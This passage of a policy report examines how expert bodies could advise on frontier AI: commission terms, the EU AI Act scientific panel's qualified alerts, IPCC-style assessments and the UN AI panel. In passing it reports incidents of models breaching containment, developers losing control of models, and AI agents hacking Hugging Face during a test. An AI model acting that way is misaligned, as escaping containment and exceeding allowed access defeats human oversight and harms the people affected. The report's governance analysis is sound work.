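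Even six months is a long time in frontier AI development. If a commission had been appointed in February 2026 to study automated research, Claude's share of Anthropic's research tasks would have grown rapidly before the commission's first report.

Baird answers that some steps shouldn't wait, and the proposal calls for independent reviewers inside companies and government safety reviews right away. Van Hollen's plan, described in *Chris Van Hollen unveils AI plan* (Giella, 2026), similarly combined a joint committee with moving existing bipartisan bills. This is reasonable if legislators keep to it, but a reluctant senator could easily use the commission as an excuse to wait. A legislature can make that excuse harder to use by listing, in the resolution that creates the commission, the bills it intends to pass in the meantime. Disclosure rules and outside audits belong on that list, since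 Representative Sam Liccardo told Saxena that large developers and safety advocates already support both. The commission's time is better spent on limits on automated research, for which nobody has a complete list of options.

The two proposals seem to solve different problems. A select committee with power over legislation could get a finished bill past eight committees, while a commission could work out what a bill on automated research should contain. Congress could create both, though each might then wait for the other. If it can have only one, the expert commission would be better unless the committee would get real powers. As a permanent alternative, Moran (2026), in *What Congress Actually Needs to Do About AI*, wants Congress to rebuild the technology office it stopped funding in 1995, which would still be there for later questions.

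### Settling the terms

A commission on frontier AI should probably last 18 months to two years, with its first report due after six months. The founding law should allow 30 days for appointments and let the commission start with seats empty, because one slow appointment could otherwise use up much of the first six months. The commission should also publish recommendations every quarter, as the NSCAI decided to do early in 2020 because waiting for the final report would have meant missing that year's budget and defence bills. It should spend its last six months helping officials and legislators act on the final report, as the NSCAI did, according to Defense Daily.

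Finding independent staff is harder. NSCAI's *Final Report* acknowledges departments for lending civilian and military personnel. These staff knew how the Pentagon worked, but people on loan have to return to their departments and may hesitate to recommend closing a future boss's office. Norwegian commissions had the same problem with secretaries from ministries. The commission should choose its own director and drafters and use borrowed staff to explain how their departments work.

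The NSCAI could rely on classified briefings from a government that wanted its help. A commission on automated research would need companies' internal records, but the accord that their chief executives signed with Trump in September is voluntary, as noted in Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026). The commission should therefore have the power to subpoena documents, as the 9/11 Commission did. Companies will object that their secrets could leak. The commission could put trade secrets in a confidential annex, much as the NSCAI sent Congress its recommendations on foreign threats in a classified one. The law should still make openness the default, since EPIC had to sue the NSCAI before it would hold open meetings and release thousands of pages of records.

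Recommendations should come with draft legislation. The NSCAI attached bill text and a funding table to its first set, and R Street, a think tank, credits the Solarium commission's results partly to its "singular focus on legislative action". Four of the Solarium's members were sitting legislators who could introduce the text themselves. But members may start to prefer proposals that fit this year's bill. Lamberth (2021) welcomed the NSCAI recommendations in the defence act for 2022 but regretted the lack of stronger measures on recruiting talent and on research infrastructure. A commission can limit this risk by publishing a second list of proposals that it thinks are right but can't yet turn into law.

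The founding law should also name a successor to the commission. Nobody named one for the NSCAI, and its former chair, Eric Schmidt, paid for the team to continue as a private project, as Air & Space Forces Magazine reported. This kept the team's knowledge together, but its funder had his own interests in the technology. SB 53 provides for modest public follow-up by requiring California's Department of Technology to review the law's main definitions every year and recommend changes. For a federal commission, the Government Accountability Office, which audits agencies for Congress, could publish each recommendation's status after one year and again after two. It should count partial adoption separately and mark any work that was already under way before the commission reported. The members should agree at the start to return for a week after the first review, while they still remember the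 reasons for their recommendations.

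## Combining set questions with a right to raise the alarm

A standing body, unlike a temporary commission, can keep answering officials' questions while watching for dangers they have missed. The EU set up such a body in 2026. Its AI scientific panel advises the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. The AI Office can give the panel tasks, and the panel can send the AI Office a *qualified alert*, a reasoned warning of systemic risk from a particular model. The law grants both powers, but most of the detailed rules make the requested work easier.

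### The members

Article 68 of the AI Act created the panel, and the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) contains the detailed rules. The Commission appointed 60 members, the maximum, on 1 June 2026 for renewable two-year terms.

Members may not work for a provider of AI systems or general-purpose models, or have a contract with one that could affect their independence. They must also declare their interests publicly. The declaration form in the European Commission's *Call for Expression of Interest for the Establishment of a Scientific Panel* (2025) covers jobs, consultancies and research funding over the previous five years, so someone who had recently left a developer would have to disclose it but would not be disqualified.

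The regulation also calls for one to three members from each of the 30 countries in the European Economic Area (the EU plus Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway), if suitable people apply, and reserves at least 48 seats for their nationals. Zenner (2025) explained in *Europe's Advanced AI Strategy Depends on a Scientific Panel* that member states pressed for quotas because the Commission needed their approval for the regulation, which gave them leverage. Zenner, who advises a member of the European Parliament, doubted that a country as small as Malta or Cyprus would have an expert fully prepared for the job, and wanted people who had tested advanced models from outside the companies that build them.

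The quotas still left room for well-known outsiders. The European Commission's list has 49 members from 29 of the 30 countries (Liechtenstein has none) and 11 from elsewhere, one short of the limit of 12. Those 11 include the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio.

### A requested task

Suppose a Danish regulator is investigating a recruitment tool and can't tell whether a fault comes from the tool or from the general-purpose model it is built on. The regulator can ask the panel for help, but the request goes through the AI Office. The AI Office has two weeks to decide whether the request is necessary and proportionate, and also considers how busy the panel is and whether other countries need the panel's help. If the AI Office refuses, it must give the regulator its reasons.

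If the Commission agrees, it consults the panel's chair and appoints a rapporteur, who leads the work, and two contributors. It must ask members before appointing them, and it considers expertise, availability, conflicts of interest and security. With three people per task, 60 members could in principle handle 20 tasks at once. If at least three members want outside evidence, the chair may ask the secretariat to organise a hearing.

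The AI Office can also start a task itself, for example by asking how to classify a model or which tests to use on it. Either way, the secretariat publishes any resulting opinion without undue delay, leaving out trade secrets and anything that would disclose the EU's "strategic interests". The regulation lets the panel's rules of procedure settle how the other 57 members take part. It does not require the AI Office to reply.

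### A qualified alert

Under the European Commission's *Article 90*, the panel can send an alert if it has reason to suspect that a general-purpose model poses a "concrete identifiable risk at Union level" or meets the Act's conditions for systemic risk. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* (2026) explains that the Act presumes a model meets those conditions if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, and that the Commission can also designate models with equivalent capabilities or impact. Providers of models with systemic risk have extra duties, including risk assessment and incident reporting.

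An alert goes through five steps:

1. Members decide to prepare one. They can do this at any time, and they don't need anyone's permission.
2. They write down the provider's contact point, the facts and their reasons. They can include information they have gathered themselves.
3. At least 31 of the 60 members vote for it.
4. The panel sends it to the AI Office through a secure channel.
5. The AI Office has two weeks from receiving a complete alert to decide whether to use its powers. It can demand documents, evaluate the model or ask the provider to take particular measures. If it decides to do none of these, it closes the alert.

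Before acting, the AI Office informs the AI Board, on which the member states sit. The secretariat then appoints a rapporteur and two contributors to advise on the measures, so a successful alert becomes a requested task.

Two weeks is much quicker than the year British governments normally took to answer the Royal Commission on Environmental Pollution. But the AI Office can ask for more information at any time before it decides, and the alert does not count as complete until the information arrives. The regulation does not limit how often it can ask. The European Commission's *Recital 163*, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, describes alerts as triggering follow-ups such as investigations, but Article 90 allows the Commission to use its powers without obliging it to.

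An alert must also concern a model with an identifiable provider, so the UK AI Security Institute's letter to the Prime Minister, which was about AI development as a whole, would not qualify. Members could raise such a subject through other work, because the regulation lets them take up any of the panel's tasks on their own initiative, but the two-week deadline would not apply.

### Why half the panel must agree

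The Commission requires a majority for an alert because an alert can have serious consequences for a provider. Its first draft required a qualified majority. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on dangers from AI, objected in its *EU Scientific Panel Feedback* (2024) that an alert does not automatically lead the Commission to classify a model as a systemic risk. The institute asked for a simple majority, and the final regulation requires one.

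A majority also helps the people giving the warning. The AI Office would find it harder to dismiss 31 experts than three, and a company would find it harder to blame any one of them.

The drawback is that a few specialists may see a danger long before most of their colleagues can judge it. The call for members listed eight areas of expertise, from computing power to chemical and biological weapons. If members were spread evenly and each covered one area, each area would have seven or eight specialists, who would have to persuade at least 23 people from other fields. Absences also count against an alert, because the regulation requires a majority of all members, not only of those voting. If only 45 members voted, an alert would need 31 of their votes, or 69%. The panel's rules of procedure must provide for votes by "silence procedure", in which members who do not object by a deadline count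 as agreeing. Using it for alerts would largely remove the problem of absence, though an alert that passed because 20 members had missed the request would carry less weight.

The wording of the ballot may matter as much as the threshold. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an inquiry costs the company and the AI Office 1 unit in total and would prevent 50 units of harm if the suspicion is correct. The inquiry is then worth holding if the chance of that exceeds 1/50, or 2%. A member who votes yes only if the model is probably dangerous is requiring a 50% chance. The Act's test, "reason to suspect", is much closer to 2%, so members should vote on whether there is reason to suspect a danger, not on whether they believe the model is dangerous.

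Requiring a majority seems reasonable for a formal alert that names a company, but a smaller group should also be able to raise a concern. The EU could let ten members send the AI Office a confidential notice that it must answer in writing. This would put very little burden on a provider, and it would leave a record if the ten turned out to be right.

### What the rules reward

The regulation treats the two kinds of work quite differently.

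| | Task requested by the AI Office | Alert that members start |
|---|---|---|
| Pay for the people who write it | Yes | No |
| Access to company documents | The rapporteur can apply | Someone must first make a member rapporteur |
| What the AI Office must do with the result | Nothing specified | Decide within two weeks |
| Publication | Required, except for secrets | Not required |

The preamble says that experts should receive adequate pay for tasks the AI Office requests, because they are helping to enforce EU law. It gives no reason for leaving out work they start themselves, though the concern is probably that members could bill the public for investigating whatever interested them. But an alert serves enforcement just as much, and a careful one takes time. If three members each spend 15 days on an alert, they work 45 days unpaid between them, while colleagues on a requested task receive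 a fee. A small annual allowance, perhaps 100 paid days that the members allocate by vote, would fund alerts while limiting the expense.

Getting information from a company is harder. Only a rapporteur can apply, and at least a third of the panel (20 of 60) must support the application. It must show that the rapporteur can't do the task without the documents and is not asking for more than the task needs. The AI Office has two weeks from a complete application to decide whether the request is necessary and proportionate. If it agrees, the Commission may demand the documents from the company. If it refuses, it must give reasons. The AI Office regularly reports its decisions to the AI Board.

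Members cannot appoint their own rapporteur. The Commission could appoint one for members preparing an alert, because sending alerts is one of the panel's official tasks, but it doesn't have to. Until it does, members have to rely on public information, their own experiments and whatever people are willing to tell them. A hearing doesn't help if a company employee is nervous about being identified, because the secretariat must publish who took part.

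Even when an application succeeds, only the rapporteur and the two contributors may see the documents, but the alert needs 31 votes. At least 28 of those votes must therefore come from members who have not seen the evidence and have to trust three colleagues' account of it.

The process also takes time. Suppose the AI Office spends two weeks on the application, the company takes three to answer, the rapporteur needs two to draft the alert, the panel takes one to vote, and the AI Office uses its final two weeks. That makes ten weeks, compared with five for an alert based on information the members already have. (Only the two-week periods come from the regulation.)

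The Commission says these limits are needed to protect trade secrets and confidential business information. In *Submission to the European Commission on the establishment of the Scientific Panel*, Shrishak argued that this protection should not hinder the panel, because EU law already binds its members to professional secrecy. Shrishak wanted the references to trade secrets deleted, but the Commission kept them in the final text.

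The Commission has a good argument for limiting how many people see the documents. Details of how a company trains or secures its best model would be valuable to rivals and hostile governments, and punishing a member who leaked them would not make them secret again. But that is not a reason for the AI Office to decide whether the panel needs the documents. If 20 independent experts think they are necessary, the AI Office could reasonably keep only a veto on security grounds. The EU could also let a few more members read the documents in a secure room before the vote, so that the majority did not depend on three people.

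### The AI Office's several roles

The AI Office runs the panel's secretariat jointly with the Joint Research Centre, the Commission's in-house science service. The reason given in the preamble is efficiency, which is fair, because a separate secretariat would cost more and might not know what the enforcers were working on. The secretariat identifies conflicts of interest, organises hearings and monitors whether members carry out their assigned tasks. It also proposes the panel's rules of procedure, and the panel can adopt only rules the secretariat agrees to.

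The AI Office therefore requests much of the panel's work, screens requests from everyone else, helps to run the panel and judges its alerts. This gives it a good deal of control over the panel's agenda, even if nobody there intends to use it. An alert about a model that the AI Office had recently found acceptable would be awkward, because it would also be a criticism of the AI Office.

In that case the members would have few ways to appeal. The AI Office has to give reasons when it refuses a national authority's request or an application for documents, but the regulation does not require it to give reasons when it closes an alert. Alerts are also not on the list of documents that the secretariat must publish. The Future of Life Institute had asked for alerts to be published without the names of the model and its provider, and for a public summary of each decision. The rules therefore require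 a decision on each alert by a deadline but no public answer, which falls short of a duty to respond.

Members who went public would have to leave out anything confidential they had learned on the panel, since the Commission can dismiss them for revealing it. The call for members also lets the Commission dismiss anyone "no longer capable of contributing effectively to the group's deliberations", which leaves it a lot of discretion. The panel recommends its own chair and vice-chair, although the Commission appoints them. The panel recommended Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh and Nicolas Moës.

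The chair can at least speak to governments directly. In November, Ó hÉigeartaigh told the AI Board about the panel's work, according to the European Commission's *AI Board holds its tenth meeting* (2026). If the chair had a regular slot at those meetings and the right to report how many alerts the AI Office had closed, member states would have a reason to ask why the office closed them.

### What the panel has done so far

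*EU Commission counts on scientific advisers to bridge AI models’ enforcement gap* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reported that the Commission planned to rely on the panel's qualified alerts from August 2025 until it gained its full investigative powers a year later. Applications for the panel closed in September 2025, but the Commission did not appoint anyone until the following June, so nobody could have sent an alert for ten of those twelve months.

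On 9 October 2026 the panel held a special meeting with Henna Virkkunen, a Commission vice-president. According to the European Commission, they discussed monitorability (how well people can follow what a model is doing and why), recursive self-improvement (AI systems helping to build better AI systems), and incidents in which developers had lost control of models. Virkkunen called these incidents very serious. By then the Commission had sent safety questions to about ten companies with the most advanced models, according to TVN24's *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją*.

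The panel then helped write further questions. The European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting* says that members contributed to the AI Office's requests for information from OpenAI and Anthropic. The requests covered every case in which a model had breached containment, whether any of these cases had affected the EU, and what the companies had since changed in their risk assessments and safety practices.

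The members were helping officials ask companies better questions. This work is useful but fits neither formal route well, since the members were neither answering a question from the AI Office nor sending an alert. Some of the companies' answers may be the evidence that a later alert needs. However, the AI Office makes the requests, and the regulation does not guarantee that the whole panel will see the replies.

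The second regular meeting, on 23 November, was the first that members attended in person. The AI Office set out where it wanted scientific help and invited members to suggest topics to discuss with it. That afternoon, almost six months after their appointment, members were still working out the scope of their initial work on evaluations, cyber risk, manipulation, weapons of mass destruction and loss of control.

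By then, the Commission had not announced any opinion or qualified alert from the panel. This is fairly good evidence that the panel had not finished an opinion, because the secretariat has to publish opinions unless they contain secrets. It is much weaker evidence that the panel had not sent an alert, since it could have done so without the public finding out.

It is too early to conclude that the alert power has failed. The AI Office was already investigating the best-known incidents, so an alert about them would have told it little. The power matters more when officials haven't noticed a danger or don't want to act on it, and neither situation has publicly arisen yet. Still, other experts had warned the public sooner. In September the UN's scientific panel on AI, which Bengio co-chairs, published a brief on AI agents that had hacked the platform Hugging Face during an OpenAI test, as dpa-AFX's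 *UN Panel Calls For Stronger Safeguards As AI Agents Advance* reported. The UN panel could publish its concerns, while the EU panel could help a regulator question the companies.

### The Advisory Forum

The EU keeps its independent experts apart from the people with a stake in the rules, who sit on a separate Advisory Forum. The Commission appointed the forum on the same day as the panel. It has 174 members, chosen from more than 700 applicants, according to Tecnica della Scuola's *AI Scientific Panel e Advisory Forum dell’Unione Europea*. They come from companies, civil society and universities. The European Commission's *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026) adds that standards bodies and EU agencies for cybersecurity and fundamental rights have a permanent role.

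The Forum advises on the whole AI Act, including technical standards and practical problems in applying the law. It elects its own leaders, one for its commercial members and one for the rest. The European Commission's *The AI Act Advisory Forum holds its second meeting* reports that the AI Office presented possible subjects for advice. Members discussed AI companions or AI agents in small groups, and also discussed the Forum's future work.

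Article 90 lets only the scientific panel send alerts. This is sensible, because companies on the Forum could otherwise vote on warnings about themselves or their rivals. The Forum is better suited to the value judgements that technical advice leaves open. If the panel reported that a safeguard would stop most attackers but also block 2% of honest scientists' requests, the AI Office could ask the Forum whether that trade-off was reasonable.

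## Setting the scope of an international assessment

The EU's panel advises a single regulator, which can act on the advice. An international assessment goes to dozens of governments, none of which has to act on it, and the experts who write it are usually not allowed to make recommendations. They work under the formula "policy-relevant but not policy-prescriptive", which the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) made familiar and the UN adapted for its own AI panel in 2025. Experts can still influence what governments discuss, because someone has to decide which subjects an assessment covers, how it sorts them and which futures it describes.

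### What the formula allows

The formula distinguishes describing the consequences of a choice from recommending one. "Once a company publishes a model's weights, nobody can recall them" is policy-relevant because it bears on whether to allow publication, while "Governments should ban publication" is prescriptive. Advice of the form "if you want X, do Y" is acceptable because the reader chooses the aim.

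The rule lets governments that disagree about policy share the cost of one assessment and accept its findings without accepting anyone's policy programme. It also makes it harder for scientists to present their own preferences as results.

But experts can come very close to prescribing policy. In its preliminary report, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026), the UN's new body, called platforms for dialogue between developers, governments and scientists "critical" and described a UN-based platform as "one promising option". This doesn't tell anyone what to do, but a government that wants to keep the UN out of AI would be unlikely to consider it neutral.

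People outside the panel can also add the recommendation. When the panel released that report on 1 July, UN Secretary-General Guterres told governments "Do not wait", according to The National's *UN warns AI is advancing faster than science and regulation* (2026). On 21 September, the day the panel published its brief on the Hugging Face break-in, 22 countries declared that AI must remain under human direction and called for exploring a new international institution, dpa-AFX reported. Diplomats had probably drafted most of the declaration before they saw the brief, but they could now cite it as scientific support.

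### What governments control at the IPCC

Two UN agencies founded the IPCC in 1988, and its members are governments. A report goes through four main stages:

1. Experts draft an outline, and the governments approve it.
2. Governments and other organisations nominate authors, and an elected bureau chooses among them.
3. The authors write drafts, and outside experts and governments comment.
4. The governments approve the summary for policymakers line by line, by consensus. They accept the full report without going through each line.

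Governments control the questions at the start of an IPCC assessment and the wording of its most widely read part at the end. The authors attend the final session and can resist a sentence that contradicts their chapters. The IPCC is mostly what this report calls a commissioned body, and the nearly 200 governments requesting the work have to agree on the commission.

Governments have used both powers. In April 2014 they removed figures from a summary that grouped countries' emissions by income, although the figures stayed in the full report. The dispute was about the grouping, which could affect who had to cut emissions. Nobody had shown that the numbers were wrong. In February 2025 governments failed to agree on the outline of a report about measuring carbon removal, and put off the decision.

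Governments find it hard to disown a summary they have approved line by line, but the process is slow. Oweke's *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* puts an IPCC assessment cycle at six to seven years. A cycle that had begun when ChatGPT came out in November 2022 would end in late 2028 at the earliest, so a frontier AI assessment can't copy the whole procedure.

### How carbon removal entered the scenarios

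Even with this much government control, the experts' scenarios may have put removing carbon dioxide from the air on the agenda. Outside research groups produce most of the IPCC's scenarios, using computer models that look for the cheapest way to meet a climate target, and the IPCC's authors collect and compare the results. In the 2014 report, most scenarios that were likely to keep warming below 2°C relied on removing large amounts of carbon dioxide later in the century. The main method was to grow plants, burn them for energy, and capture and bury the carbon dioxide, which nobody had done on anything like the necessary scale.

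A simplified example with invented prices shows why a model would choose it. Suppose that avoiding a tonne of emissions today costs $50 and removing a tonne in 55 years will cost $200.

- If the model discounts future costs at 5% a year, the later removal counts as 200 / 1.05⁵⁵, or about $14 today. The model postpones the work.
- At 2% a year, it counts as 200 / 1.02⁵⁵, or about $67. The model cuts emissions now.

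The discount rate depends partly on a value judgement about how much people today owe to people in the future. A minister who saw only the finished pathway could easily miss that judgement.

In *The politics of anticipation*, Beck and Mahony (2018) argued that such pathways have a "world-making" power, meaning that they can create new political realities. On this view, carbon removal became a policy option because it was in the scenarios, before governments had seriously debated whether they wanted it. A government that accepted the 2°C limit seemed to have accepted removal as well. Critics also feared that the promise of removal would give politicians a reason to delay expensive emissions cuts.

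Nobody seems to have answered Beck and Mahony directly, but defenders of the scenarios already had a reply. In 2014, Ottmar Edenhofer, who co-chaired the IPCC's work on cutting emissions, and his colleague Jan Minx had compared scientists to mapmakers and politicians to navigators. Governments had chosen the 2°C limit themselves, and after decades of rising emissions there were few ways left to meet it. The summary that governments approved also warned that the availability and scale of carbon removal were uncertain. Leaving carbon removal out would also have controlled the agenda, by hiding an option.

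This is a good answer to anyone who accuses the modellers of recommending carbon removal, but a weaker one to Beck and Mahony, because presenting mostly one kind of pathway also influences which one people choose. The IPCC's 2018 report on 1.5°C of warming took a better approach by highlighting four pathways, one of which avoided burning plants and burying the carbon and relied instead on people using much less energy.

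It is unclear how much the earlier scenarios changed policy. In the 2015 Paris Agreement, governments aimed to balance emissions and removals in the second half of the century, but they might have wanted that even without the scenarios.

AI scenarios can leave out an option. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) says that progress up to 2030 could plateau, continue at its current rate, or accelerate dramatically if AI systems speed up AI research. Its executive summary gives shortages of data and energy as examples of what might slow progress, but does not mention that governments could decide to slow it, so readers might think the pace of AI is beyond anyone's control. The report could add a scenario in which governments cap the computing power available to unsupervised AI research, and describe the drawbacks as carefully as the benefits, without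 recommending the policy.

### Two AI assessments

The *International AI Safety Report* grew out of the 2023 AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. Britain, as host, commissioned Yoshua Bengio to lead it, and the UK government (2025) promised to provide a secretariat until participating countries agreed on a permanent home. The UK government says the report's guiding principles drew on the IPCC's practice, but they did not include line-by-line approval by governments.

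The UN panel is newer. The General Assembly appointed its 40 members in February 2026, and they first met in March. They published their preliminary report four months later, and their first full report is due in 2027.

| | *International AI Safety Report 2026* | UN scientific panel |
|---|---|---|
| Who sets the scope | The chair and writers, after consultation | The General Assembly sets limits, and the panel chooses within them |
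| Who writes | More than 30 independent writers, led by the chair | The 40 members, with help from UN staff |
| Who can object | Nominees of over 30 countries and organisations, who give technical feedback only | The members, whose broad consensus the text needs. Governments can comment |
| Who publishes | The secretariat, which British and Canadian institutes share. Britain owns the copyright | The panel, through the UN but without its approval |

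A government therefore has much less control over either text than it has over an IPCC summary. For the first safety report, the UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024) gave the chair the final word on scope, writers and wording. Country nominees who still disagreed after seeing a near-final version could have their views noted in a footnote or appendix. This is a simple way to handle objections, because it lets dissenters tell readers about a dispute without letting them delete the disputed sentence. Those procedures applied only to the first report. For the 2026 edition, the writers considered reviewers' feedback and used it "where appropriate".

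The chair and writers used their freedom over scope to narrow that edition to risks that arise at the frontier of AI capabilities. They dropped bias, environmental impacts, privacy and copyright, which the 2025 edition had covered. Bengio explained that careful analysis is especially valuable where uncertainty is high, and that a narrower report would complement other work, including the UN panel's.

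This division of labour is sensible if the UN panel covers the rest, but neither body can require anything of the other. If the UN panel also spent most of its effort on frontier risks, the dropped subjects would get less attention from both.

The two bodies also share people. Bengio chairs one and co-chairs the other, while Teresa Ludermir and Bernhard Schölkopf are senior advisers to the first and members of the second. This makes it easier to avoid duplication, but it can also lead both bodies to frame an issue the same way. For example, both reports describe an "evidence dilemma". In the February report, the dilemma is that governments that act too early may entrench rules that don't work, while governments that wait may leave society exposed. The UN panel cites that report when it discusses the dilemma, but its executive summary mentions only that the evidence may come too late, which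 makes waiting look worse even though the summary doesn't recommend anything. A later chapter adds that acting now means acting without enough scientific grounding.

### Categories that other people copy

A definition can last longer than any finding, because lawyers and officials reuse it. In *How the UN's Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI*, Salvaggio (2026) objected to the UN panel's definition of AI systems as machines that "perceive, learn and act", because it leaves out the people who design and train them. The OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, had moved in the same direction in 2023, when it dropped "human-defined" from the phrase "human-defined objectives" in its 2019 definition.

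Salvaggio expects policies to have the same blind spot. Perhaps some will, but the EU's AI Act has a similar definition and still puts detailed duties on companies. Legislators who want to hold developers responsible can name them in a separate provision.

Sorting developments into risks and opportunities may influence how officials respond to them. McNeil (2026) pointed out in *UN Scientific Panel Warns of AI Concentration, But UN’s Vision Entrenches It* that these labels reflect political assumptions about what AI is for. Suppose an American company builds a data centre in a poor country. An assessment could list this as an opportunity, because local firms get computing power, or as a risk, because the country becomes more dependent on a foreign company. If it appears only under "opportunities", officials will mostly ask how to attract more data centres.

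*Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), the press release accompanying the September brief from the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, describes the governance problem as moving from AI models to AI agents. The EU's qualified alerts apply to a particular model, but a government focused on agents would also have to look at the tools an agent can use, its permissions and the other agents it can contact, many of which the developer's customers control. The panel also suggests that AI safety may be becoming a matter of "collective security", a phrase diplomats normally use for threats to peace.

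### Does the UN panel control its own agenda?

A week after the preliminary report came out, Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026) wrote in *UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence* that it was unclear whether governments could filter the panel's work, or whether the panel "even sets its own agenda". Virginia Dignum had served on the UN advisory body that proposed the panel, so the criticism did not come from opponents of the idea.

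The founding resolution settles most of the formal question of who sets the panel's scope. The UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025) asks the panel for one "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive summary report" a year, plus any thematic briefs the panel "deems necessary". The co-chairs update the Assembly up to twice a year and hear its views, but the resolution gives governments no vote on the text. The UN's *FAQ*, written before the criticism, adds that members choose the topics of the briefs and that the UN does not review or approve the findings.

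The panel's first brief is stronger evidence that it can choose its own subjects. In July the panel had listed possible subjects for briefs, including the environment, child safety and the effectiveness of governance instruments. The first brief instead covered the Hugging Face break-in, which had ended only that summer, and the panel released an unedited version just as world leaders were arriving for the General Assembly. If every government had to approve an outline first, the panel could not have taken up a new subject and published on it so quickly.

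The panel wrote in July that it "stands ready to take on new tasks as set by Member States", but the resolution doesn't specify who may set a task or whether the panel may refuse. According to Oweke, governments could not agree on detailed operating principles and settled for a vague text, which leaves the panel's leaders to write its rules of procedure. The leaders could settle both questions by letting any government propose a subject, leaving the decision to the panel, and publishing the proposals it turns down.

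Tucker and colleagues' criticism of how the panel handled disagreement is better supported. They wrote that the panel has a mandate to document scientific disagreements but presented a smooth consensus instead. The resolution asks only for a synthesis and analysis of existing research. The duty to document disagreements comes from the panel's own description of its mandate, so the panel fell short of a standard it had set for itself. In its disclaimer, the panel states that members broadly agreed and that nobody had to endorse every point, but it does not identify the points in dispute.

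The panel also seems to have left out contested findings. Its other co-chair, the journalist Maria Ressa, told reporters that it required broad scientific consensus before including a finding, according to The National. This requirement affects which topics the panel covers as well as its tone. If 15 members think a danger is serious and 25 are doubtful, governments may never learn that the 15 were worried.

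In the panel's defence, it lists seven areas in the preliminary report where it could not draw confident conclusions. One is whether AI's productivity gains on individual tasks will add up to gains for the whole economy. Governments can learn from such a list what scientists don't yet know, but not where the 40 members disagree.

The September brief does somewhat better because it separates what the break-in showed from what might happen with more capable agents. At an event that day, Bengio said experts still disagree about what can be extrapolated from the evidence, according to The Straits Times' *UN AI experts warn against ‘apocalyptic’ rhetoric on risks*. Joelle Barral, a panel member who works at Google DeepMind, warned against "investing in fear". The next full report could set out both kinds of view, with the evidence for each.

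The third complaint was that nobody had explained why frontier AI and catastrophic risks got more space than the everyday harms of existing systems. Tucker and colleagues noted that this emphasis matches the research interests of some of the panel's most prominent members. The preliminary report does have sections on human rights, culture and children, so the dispute is about emphasis. The panel said only that it had focused on some of the most pressing risks and opportunities. It could have published the subjects it considered, its criteria for choosing among them, and a sentence explaining each exclusion.

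The panel does not appear to have replied to these criticisms directly. In its September press release, it repeated that the UN does not approve its findings and that the secretariat does not direct its scientific work. This helps answer the complaint about outside control, but not the ones about disagreement and priorities.

### The influence that governments kept

Oweke, who represented a bloc of 134 developing countries in the UN's AI negotiations, recalls that the bloc wanted a loose channel through which governments could guide the panel's administration. Richer countries fiercely opposed any such channel. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI Input* (2025) had suggested a compromise: an advisory council could amend the report and approve the final version by a two-thirds majority. At the IPCC, a single objector can block a sentence. Under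 the compromise, one objector could not have done so, but a large enough bloc could have rewritten the sentence.

Governments did keep control of the outer limits of the panel's scope. The resolution restricts the panel to non-military uses of AI, so it can't assess how armed forces use the same frontier models that companies sell commercially. The panel has read this limit to exclude chemical and biological misuse where it concerns the military, though it still discusses misuse by non-state groups. The scope clause therefore removes a major subject, however freely the panel runs its meetings, whereas in the American committees described earlier the procedural clauses mattered more.

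The staff are a less obvious source of influence. The panel's forty members have other jobs and held over 60 online meetings in about three months, so they need a lot of help with drafting. Officials from UN agencies served as rapporteurs, and some of those agencies have their own interests in AI policy. One good safeguard is that the editors and drafters answer to the panel on content and to the UN University only for administration. The secretaries who rewrote Norwegian commissions' drafts had no such rule.

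Timing may limit the panel more than any of this. Governments received the preliminary report only five days before the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, the annual UN meeting where the panel presents its work. The second Dialogue is on 3 and 4 May 2027. The Center on International Cooperation's *Connecting the IISP-AI to the Second Global Dialogue on AI* (2026) explains that the co-chairs must hold talks to agree on "common understandings on priority areas". If the full report again arrives in the last week, governments may have settled most of their priorities without it. Publishing short briefs over the winter would probably have more influence.

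The General Assembly is due to review the panel's terms of reference in September 2027, about four months after the full report, and may then decide whether to continue them. Governments can't edit the report, but its authors will know that those governments are about to decide the panel's future. The Assembly could reduce this pressure by renewing the panel before the report comes out and scheduling the next review after early 2029, when the current members' terms end.

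## Choosing members and answering the objection that nobody elected them

A requester can choose the members of a commissioned body by their record on similar questions, because the question is already fixed. The members of an agenda-setting body also choose the questions, and most people notice the problems they learned to look for through their own work.

As an invented example, suppose 5% of computer scientists and 40% of welfare lawyers would think to ask how a family can appeal when an AI agent wrongly stops its benefits. The chance that at least one of ten computer scientists asks this is about 40% (1 − 0.95¹⁰). Replacing two of them with welfare lawyers raises the chance to about 76% (1 − 0.95⁸ × 0.6²). On a commissioned panel that has to estimate how long a model's safeguards will hold, the same swap would replace two informed estimates with guesses.

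An agenda-setting body therefore needs a wide mix of members, but choosing the right mix requires some idea of which problems matter, and finding those problems is the body's job. In *COVID-19 and the Paradox of Scientific Advice*, the political scientist Zeynep Pamuk calls this a chicken-and-egg problem. She argues that whoever defines a committee's purpose steers the later debate before the committee has met.

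A government can reduce gaps in the body's expertise by filling the seats in two rounds. The first members publish the subjects they expect to cover and invite the public to name what is missing. The remaining seats then go to people who can cover those subjects. A parliamentary committee should probably choose this second group, since the first members are poor judges of what they have overlooked.

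### The objection

A biologist may know better than anyone how an AI model could help somebody make a weapon, but that knowledge does not settle whether this danger deserves more attention than the jobs the model will replace. A biologist has no more authority on that question than anyone else, yet a seat on an agenda-setting body gives them much more influence over it.

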